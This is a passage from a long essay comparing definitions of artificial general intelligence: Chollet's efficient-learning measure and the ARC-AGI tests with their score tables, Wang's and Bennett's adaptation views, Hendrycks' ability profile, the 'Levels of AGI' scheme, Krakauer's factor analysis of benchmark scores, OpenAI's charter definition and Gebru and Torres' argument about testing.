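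Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid such errors, a machine needs a good account of how people think and where they go wrong. Preferences also change, so the machine has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has now or those they will have in ten years. It might even shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as the click-maximising systems are thought to do.

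Legg and Hutter left the machine's goals unspecified. Russell's proposal defines them as "our objectives", but this doesn't specify whose objectives count. If one neighbour wants a quiet street and another wants a busy bar, a machine that serves both must weigh their preferences against each other. Russell refers this question to economics and moral philosophy, which have long debated it. He lists the preferences of evil people, and of people who mainly want to have more than others, among the unsolved cases.

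Russell is least hopeful about enforcement. Even if researchers solved every technical problem, someone could remove the safeguards and run a machine on a fixed objective, and he notes that society's record against malicious software is not encouraging. He also worries that people might hand over the running of civilisation bit by bit until they could no longer manage it themselves. A machine designed to protect their long-term vigour might require them to make an effort, but people who found this tiresome could choose one that did a little more for them.

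## Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's score measures how well an agent performs, regardless of how much training or built-in knowledge it needed. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet objected that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with training data or build it in themselves. Suppose two travellers can each say the same fifty sentences in Finnish. One spent a year memorising them from a phrasebook, while the other picked up the language in a month of conversation and can make up new sentences. Both would get the same score on a test of the fifty sentences, though the second is a far better learner. Testing more skills would not solve the problem, because a developer with enough data can train a system to be skilled at a thousand tasks.

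### Chollet's definition

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded to run tests based on that definition, treats AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do.

To apply the definition, an evaluator chooses a range of tasks and decides what level of skill counts as success at each. The solution to a task is the shortest program that reaches that level. For a system that succeeds, the score on the task is in essence

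*difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

and the system's intelligence is its average score over all the tasks. The three quantities are measured against the amount of information in the solution.

- *Priors* are what the system already has of the solution before it starts to practise.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while practising. Information it still has does not count again, but information it has forgotten does.
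- *Difficulty* is the part of the solution that the practice examples do not give away. The simplest program that fits every example may still fail the test, and difficulty measures how much someone would have to add to make it succeed.

Chollet's full formula also averages over the different courses of practice that could get the system to the required skill level, and lets the evaluator weight some tasks more than others.

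For example, suppose two systems succeed at a task of difficulty 0.6, and each began with a fifth of the solution. The first remembers what it sees, so its experience comes to 0.8 and its score to 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The second keeps forgetting and has to see the same things again, so its experience comes to 2.8 and its score to 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. Both perform the task equally well, but on this measure the first is three times as intelligent.

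Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his definition has the same problems with computability and the reference machine. Bennett objects to both definitions on the same grounds.

People probably also mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An elderly judge may learn new skills slowly and still decide hard cases better than any colleague. Most people would call the judge intelligent, mainly because of knowledge that Chollet's formula counts against a learner.

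As with Legg and Hutter's score, a machine with a low result can still be dangerous. One that needed an enormous number of examples to learn to break into computers could do just as much damage afterwards as one that needed only a few. Efficient learning brings a different risk, because ARC Prize expects an AGI to adapt to problems that its developers did not anticipate. That would limit what they could learn about its future abilities by testing its present skills.

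### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang has defended a related definition since 1995. Wang calls a system intelligent if it can adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources for the problems it faces. Its speed and memory are limited, new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and the tasks can be about anything. A doctor in an emergency department works in roughly these conditions.

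Wang treats intelligence as the opposite of a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or the procedure in a conventional program. Fixed abilities are often better, because they are simpler and need fewer resources in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence is an advantage only where things change, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide.

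Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. A farmer who plants according to thirty years of rainfall records is adapting, even if the weather then changes and the crop dies. The farmer would get no credit under Chollet's formula, which counts only systems that reach the required skill. Legg and Hutter, unlike Wang, think limits on resources have no place in a definition of intelligence. Their ideal agent, AIXI, solves a problem by considering every possibility, and Wang thinks few people would call that intelligent.

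Wang's definition has guided the design of a reasoning system called NARS. NARS combines small steps of inference as it runs, rather than following a set procedure for each kind of problem. It records how much evidence supports each belief and divides its time among tasks by priority. Given the same task twice, it may follow a different path and reach a different answer, because it has learned something in between. The definition is therefore useful for building a system, but it does not provide a number for comparing two systems.

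Wang's definition also leaves little room for superintelligence. If intelligence is a set of principles for coping with too little knowledge and time, a machine built on them might be much more powerful than people at certain problems, but Wang expects it to remain comprehensible because its builders would already understand those principles. That seems optimistic, since someone can understand every rule of chess and still not understand why a strong program made a particular move.

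Bennett starts from Wang's idea of adaptation but applies it to the whole system of software, hardware and surroundings. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and more. Bennett measures both the data and the energy a system needs to adapt, and sets the threshold for AGI at a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan useful experiments and work out what causes what. Comparing systems by the tasks they can complete avoids the reference machine, but it cannot rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, such as when only one can cure diseases and only the other can repair roofs.

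### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody could compute Chollet's formula, so in 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as a stand-in for it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes how they work. A solver sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, which might be to complete a pattern, to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to remove everything but the largest shape.

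The puzzles are designed to hold the denominator of Chollet's formula, prior knowledge and experience, steady. They rely only on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, so better priors give less of an advantage. Each puzzle shows only a few examples of a new rule, which provides little experience. If solvers begin with similar knowledge and see the same few examples, the share of puzzles they solve is a reasonable sign of how efficiently they learn.

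People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Each task can therefore be solved by some ordinary people, but any one person may not be able to solve them all.

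The definition has done very well by Wang's standard of fruitfulness. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered a competition on ARC-AGI-2, and the best scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered the next year's competitions on ARC-AGI-2 and its successor. Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

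The tests also drew researchers towards methods that need little data. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a model that solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1. The model has about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while large language models have billions or more. Another winning entry, CompressARC, solved between 20% and 34% after training only on the puzzle it was solving.

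ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules, work out what counts as winning and win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which takes the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time players, divides it by the number the machine needs, and squares the result. If the person takes 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 1% on that level. The machine gets no bonus for beating the person, and it can compute for any length of time between actions.

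The scores rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported the first score below in their 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and most of the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 0.37% | – |
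| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini's 0.37% was the highest of the four scores The Decoder reported at the launch in March. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

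In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI complained about the standard set-up and pointed out that commercial developers normally fit such software to each model. Chollet responded by allowing general settings that any customer can use and excluding software written for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The exclusion is sensible because, with one hand-built set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the set-up's builders knew and 0% on a game they did not.

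The adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, and it has a different winner. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%.

### What near-saturation shows

The scores are good evidence that the best models learn some new things efficiently. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a less demanding baseline than the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing much more exploration than people, even when they won. Astra kept track of the games in a compact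 algebraic notation that it made up as it played.

Bennett wrote in 2025 that models built mainly by adding data and computing power struggle with novelty "and always will", but had higher hopes for hybrids of learning and structured reasoning, such as o3. Astra's results make the claim about the first group hard to maintain, unless Astra is counted as a hybrid.

But the count of actions covers only part of what Chollet wanted to measure, because it includes a model's experience of the game and leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. People also have a great deal of prior knowledge, from evolution and everyday life, and nobody knows how to measure it on the same scale as a model's. The tests deal with this by using unfamiliar tasks, which works only if developers have not trained their models on similar ones.

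The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell what data the company used.

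The earlier tests also turned out to be incomplete. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved over 90% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A system can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-2 and still be unable to learn by exploring. A narrow system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's researchers trained a 75-million-parameter model on ARC data alone, using one processor for about four hours. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

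Near-saturation therefore shows both that the machines have become efficient learners in small, rule-governed worlds and that the tests were incomplete measures of efficient learning in general. ARC Prize similarly said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that don't involve chance, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

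This approach can show that a machine falls short of human learning, but it can never quite show that a machine matches it. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people learn easily and machines do not, and even if a machine passes one, someone may still find another that it fails. Chollet needed a proxy even though he had an unusually exact definition. This counts against the second step of the argument for danger, that researchers use proxies because they lack a definition.

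### Adaptation without generality

Chollet and ARC Prize still measure machines against people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues want to drop both this comparison and the word "general". Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people only seem general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis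 and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without those limits.

The group then asks whether existing definitions of AGI are feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and rejects them all. It considers the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because the list of valuable work keeps growing. It calls Chollet's definition inconsistent because he aims at general intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". This objection applies only to his use of the word "general", not to his measure of intelligence.

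Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible because no finite machine could perform strongly in every computable environment. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. But Legg and Hutter do not weight all problems equally, and their score is a matter of degree, so the definition can still apply to machines that do not perform strongly in every environment.

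Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Speed is easier to observe than Chollet's ratio, but it doesn't correct for earlier training, so a system that has already practised similar tasks will seem to learn a new one fast.

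This definition also influences research. Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions before it acts. They doubt that models that generate text one piece at a time can get as far, because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own software, one program it wrote for a maze game checked its predictions against what actually happened.

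They also expect specialists to beat generalists, since a system that has to both predict the shapes of proteins and fold laundry will probably do neither as well as a specialist would. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The ARC results are less favourable to this view, because general-purpose models have the highest scores on both newer tests. Specialised systems are far cheaper to train and run, however, and Chen's came close to the leading general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-2.

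### The ends that learning serves

Someone who learns quickly can learn to forge signatures as quickly as to set bones. In Chollet's formula, the evaluator decides which tasks to include and how much each one counts, so an evaluator who gave weight only to fraud would still get a valid measure of intelligence at fraud. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the goal of each game for themselves, but the designer has already fixed it. A machine that is good at this might also be good at discovering what people want, which Russell's assistance games require, but it would still need a reason to act on what it learned.

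Wang's definition allows no limit on the content of the tasks a system may receive, and NARS adds further tasks through its own reasoning. People could try to restrict what such a system does, but the restriction would have to come from outside the definition. Bennett does not separate goals from intelligence. A system's body and surroundings imply its goals, and its purpose is simply what it does. This is a neat way to describe a living creature, but if a machine does harm, critics can no longer make the usual complaint that it is not doing what its makers intended. They would have to object to the makers' intentions or appeal to the interests of everyone else.

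Goldfeder and colleagues come closest to including goals in the definition, because they require that tasks beyond human ability have "utility". They added the word to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, but they leave others to define it, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as candidates. They consider the choice largely separate from their argument, though it would determine what their machines learn to do. For example, a new way to make people gamble has economic value, but a society might well agree that it doesn't want one.

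## Intelligence as matching human abilities or human work

Most definitions of AGI still rest, for good reasons, on comparing machines with people, though Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the comparison. People are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so a definition based on them does not first have to settle what intelligence is in the abstract. Psychologists have spent over a century listing human mental abilities and writing tests for them, and governments and employers keep long lists of jobs. Anyone can use either list to measure a machine's progress. The results also mean something to people outside the field. A nurse would learn very little from a Legg–Hutter score of 0.3 but a great deal from a finding that a machine can do most of what nurses do.

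### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in three tiers: Spearman's general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning about unfamiliar problems below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory from a century of factor analysis, and by the 2000s almost every major intelligence test that clinicians give one-to-one was based on it, explicitly or implicitly.

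*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the full theory also covers smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They use ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points is an AGI by their definition.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
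|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
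| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Mark every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in two years, but GPT-5's scores were very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, because it did not keep learning from its conversations. Developers work around this by giving the model long transcripts and documents to reread each time, using working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They warn that this one takes a lot of computation, fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and makes a system look more general than it is.

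The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half of the score, GPT-5 would get 68% instead of 57%. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A score based on that comparison might multiply the ten results instead of adding them, and GPT-5 would then get zero because at least one of its results is zero. They therefore recommend publishing all ten results.

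Hendrycks and colleagues explain that their "well-educated adult", represented by a score of 100%, has mastered everything in the tests, which few graduates have. Some questions are culturally specific, and graders use their own judgement, so two graders may give the same model different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) asks whether a test adapted from psychology measures the same thing in a machine. For example, a person who can repeat fifty random digits has an exceptional memory, but a program can store them in a file.

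These scores are old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed them in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, took its figures from the same table. GPT-5 scored zero for inferring unstated rules from feedback. GPT-6 Astra did this very well in ARC-AGI-3 about a year later, so it would probably score higher on reasoning at least. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that some model would reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*.

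A machine could also be dangerous despite a low score on this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can attack a country's infrastructure and AI that can carry out AI research without people. They note that such systems may arrive before or after AGI. Even people who agreed on their definition of AGI would therefore not know from it when to expect these dangers.

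### Levels instead of a finishing line

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) favors a series of stages over a single endpoint. After comparing nine definitions, it concludes that a good one should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally, and should separate performance (how well the system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it can do). The examples in the table below are the paper's own, from 2023.

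| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

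The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A competent AGI must reach the median on most non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills. The best language models of September 2023 reached the median for short essays and simple code but not for mathematics or factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues placed them at the emerging level.

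Several rival definitions fit on this scale. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGI fits the emerging level, Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can fits the competent level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits the virtuoso level. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just have different levels in mind.

The definition is incomplete, however, because Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, and want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. Diario TI reported that Forrester had described GPT-6 Astra as an early competent AGI, but Forrester used its own criteria. The table also has only two degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel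 criticised this and proposed five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

A DeepMind group that included Morris and Legg returned to the problem of measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026). The paper lists ten faculties. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, they include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) as separate entries, but not mathematics or reading. Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems with private tests that independent auditors have checked, and to give the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would then get a percentile relative to those adults for every faculty. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they say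 that good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. Such a profile would be rarer among people than that suggests, because few people are above the median in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would be.

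Even a perfect profile would not show how a system tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues treat willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as separate properties that need their own tests.

### Whether AI abilities share one factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern of correlations rather than the ability to do many things. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models by treating them as if they were people taking a set of tests. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though 58% of the scores are missing. Most of the analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

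Krakauer's method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this combination, called the first component, accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number can summarize each model's scores. In human test results, the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation. For the 19 models, it accounted for 90%, with almost equal weight on each test.

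Some of this arises because newer models are better at almost everything, which makes scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, the share fell to 77%. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found 66% in a sample of 591 models. AI scores on these tests seem to share a general factor at least as strong as the human one.

A strong common factor does not mean that any of the models is generally intelligent. The method detects only differences between models, so it misses any weakness they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, and if every model did, that test would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis. A strong common factor is therefore compatible with the uneven profiles Hendrycks and colleagues found. The models were also trained on much the same text and with much the same methods, which could produce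 the correlations without any single underlying ability.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, because when he removes it, seven of the ten correlations between tests become negative, and the average is −0.24. But the arithmetic alone would produce roughly this result. Removing a component with equal weights on five tests leaves remainders that add up to zero for each model, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding. This suggests two clusters of ability under the general one.

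The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the factor's share, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the next six months. He attributes the decline to companies starting to specialise. But each figure is based on only seven models, and some of the decline may have come from tests becoming too easy to separate the best models. The share was 64% for four later models on four tests, but that sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

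If one factor explained all the differences in models' abilities, the weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' score would hardly matter, since any sensible set of weights would rank the models in the same order. Krakauer thinks models' abilities are becoming more varied, partly because models now use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. He compares testing such a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system with its tools, and would give human participants the same tools. They concede that, under this approach, giving a model a calculator seems to make it more intelligent.

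### Human work as the yardstick

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Business Standard divides this definition into breadth across different kinds of work and the autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. Work is a practical measure because a job combines many abilities in the proportions someone needs, and its wage roughly reflects how much others value the result. An employer can also judge the work without a theory of the mind that produced it.

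The best evidence would come from giving a system and experienced workers the same assignments, drawn from a fair sample of the economy, and having judges compare the results without knowing who or what produced them. The test would have to count the help the system needed, because a machine that requires constant supervision is not highly autonomous. Published results fall short of this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores show progress toward what the charter describes, but they do not alone show that Astra does the work better than the people who do it now.

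Someone would also have to decide how to measure "most", such as by number of workers or by pay. Imagine a town with 60 carers who earn 20 an hour, 30 clerks who earn 40 and 10 lawyers who earn 200. A system that outperformed every clerk and lawyer but no carer would cover 40% of the workers and 73% of the pay, so it would count as AGI only if "most" were measured by pay. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues guessed that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

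Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They add that a system produces value only when it is in use, and law or custom may keep it out of a job it could do well. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Profit, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used in their contract, would be easier to measure, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

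One of OpenAI's promises depends on its definition of AGI. The charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But a company that did not want to stop could read "most economically valuable work" strictly and say its rival was not close to AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity without defining AGI.

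### What "human-level" leaves open

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" does not refer to a definite property. One reason is that there is no standard human to compare with. Another is that human competence suits a particular environment. People are poor at long sums and good at conversation largely because of the environment they adapted to.

Majumdar's alternative is to make every claim about AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent's generality is then its average performance:

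*G(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A)*

Here *μ(τ)* is the probability of task *τ*, and *Π(τ, A)* is how well agent *A* does at it within the budget. Suppose a person scores 0.6 at both office work and care work, while a machine scores 0.9 at office work and 0.3 at care work. The machine averages 0.78, above human level, if 80% of the tasks are office work, but 0.48, below human level, if only 30% are. Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine causes the same kind of problem, because it also determines how much each environment counts.

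Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. But if performance runs from 0 to 1 and one task in a hundred is replaced, the average can move by no more than 0.01, so only a system very near the threshold would cross it. Small changes to the tasks themselves, such as rewording every question, could lower the average much more.

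Another theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI, so a self-improving system could not rely on one to certify its successors. Testers can still estimate how a particular system performs on a particular set of tasks, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Majumdar's argument is therefore strongest against claims that a machine has reached human level when they don't specify the tasks. Even if "human level" means nothing without a comparison, developers can still build a system to meet a definite standard.

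### What each yardstick leads people to build

A zero in a model's ability profile gives researchers an obvious target. According to ZDNet Korea, Hendrycks' group thinks that continual learning is the only missing ability that needs a research breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering can supply the rest. The group attributes weak hearing largely to companies' priorities, since a start-up, Sesame AI, already does better at it than the leading companies. But a model that kept learning after its release could change in ways that no earlier test had covered, so achieving this clearly defined goal would create a new risk.

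The order in which developers fill gaps in a system's abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with expert knowledge of chemical engineering but poor ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A score that adds up ten domains does not discourage developers from building such a system, because a point for one ability is worth the same as a point for another.

Testing companies have also moved towards economic measures. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered and added others that include economically useful work, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Morris and colleagues objected that targeting profit alone could introduce alignment risks,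 because fraud can be profitable.

The charter also makes autonomy part of the goal, so a system that needs less human direction is closer to success. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Under their definition, people could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant, whereas under the charter's definition that restraint would look like falling short of the goal. The choice of definition directly affects people's control of running systems. It has less effect on unemployment, because machines that outperformed people at most paid work could displace them whether or not anyone called the machines AGI.

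### A social goal or a measurement

Critics object that definitions based on human abilities or human work present a value judgment as a measurement of intelligence. Even if the measurement is accurate, someone has decided that memory and mathematics count but cooking does not, or that paid work counts but looking after one's own parents does not. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Blair Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", which agents, their surroundings and the people who measure them produce together.

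Defenders can reply that every useful measurement involves such choices, and that a vague goal involves them too, but less visibly. Morris and colleagues write that "the act of measurement helps us crisply define our goals", and want a wide range of people to help choose the tasks. A critic who thinks that care work deserves more weight can point to its absence from the table. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is also somewhat independent, because psychologists developed it long before anyone had a stake in whether GPT-5 would pass. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that this independence does not extend to how researchers adapt the tests for machines, weight the results and certify an AGI, and says that they should disclose those choices.

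The reply addresses the charge of concealment better than the charge that a few people are choosing for everyone else. Publishing the weights lets people outside the company criticise them but gives them no say in choosing the weights. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and not just by AI labs, but he did not say whether deciding what counts as AGI is one of them.

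## The case that an undefined aim cannot be pursued safely

Some critics think nobody should try to build AGI under any of these definitions. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for this view in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, because engineers have no adequate way to test a system that is supposed to do everything.

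### The testing argument

Their engineering argument has four steps:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know its uses and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. AGI has no stated uses or conditions, because its developers want it to do any task anywhere.
3. So nobody can adequately test AGI for safety.
4. So researchers should build scoped systems, which have stated uses and conditions.

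Safety engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power do work this way. They write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that this argument depends on showing that the system behaves as specified and that engineers have analysed every hazard. Makers of self-driving cars also write down an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car should work safely. If the domain covers only motorways in dry weather, testers can leave out snow, and the car must not drive in snow. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), several regulatory frameworks now rely on these descriptions.

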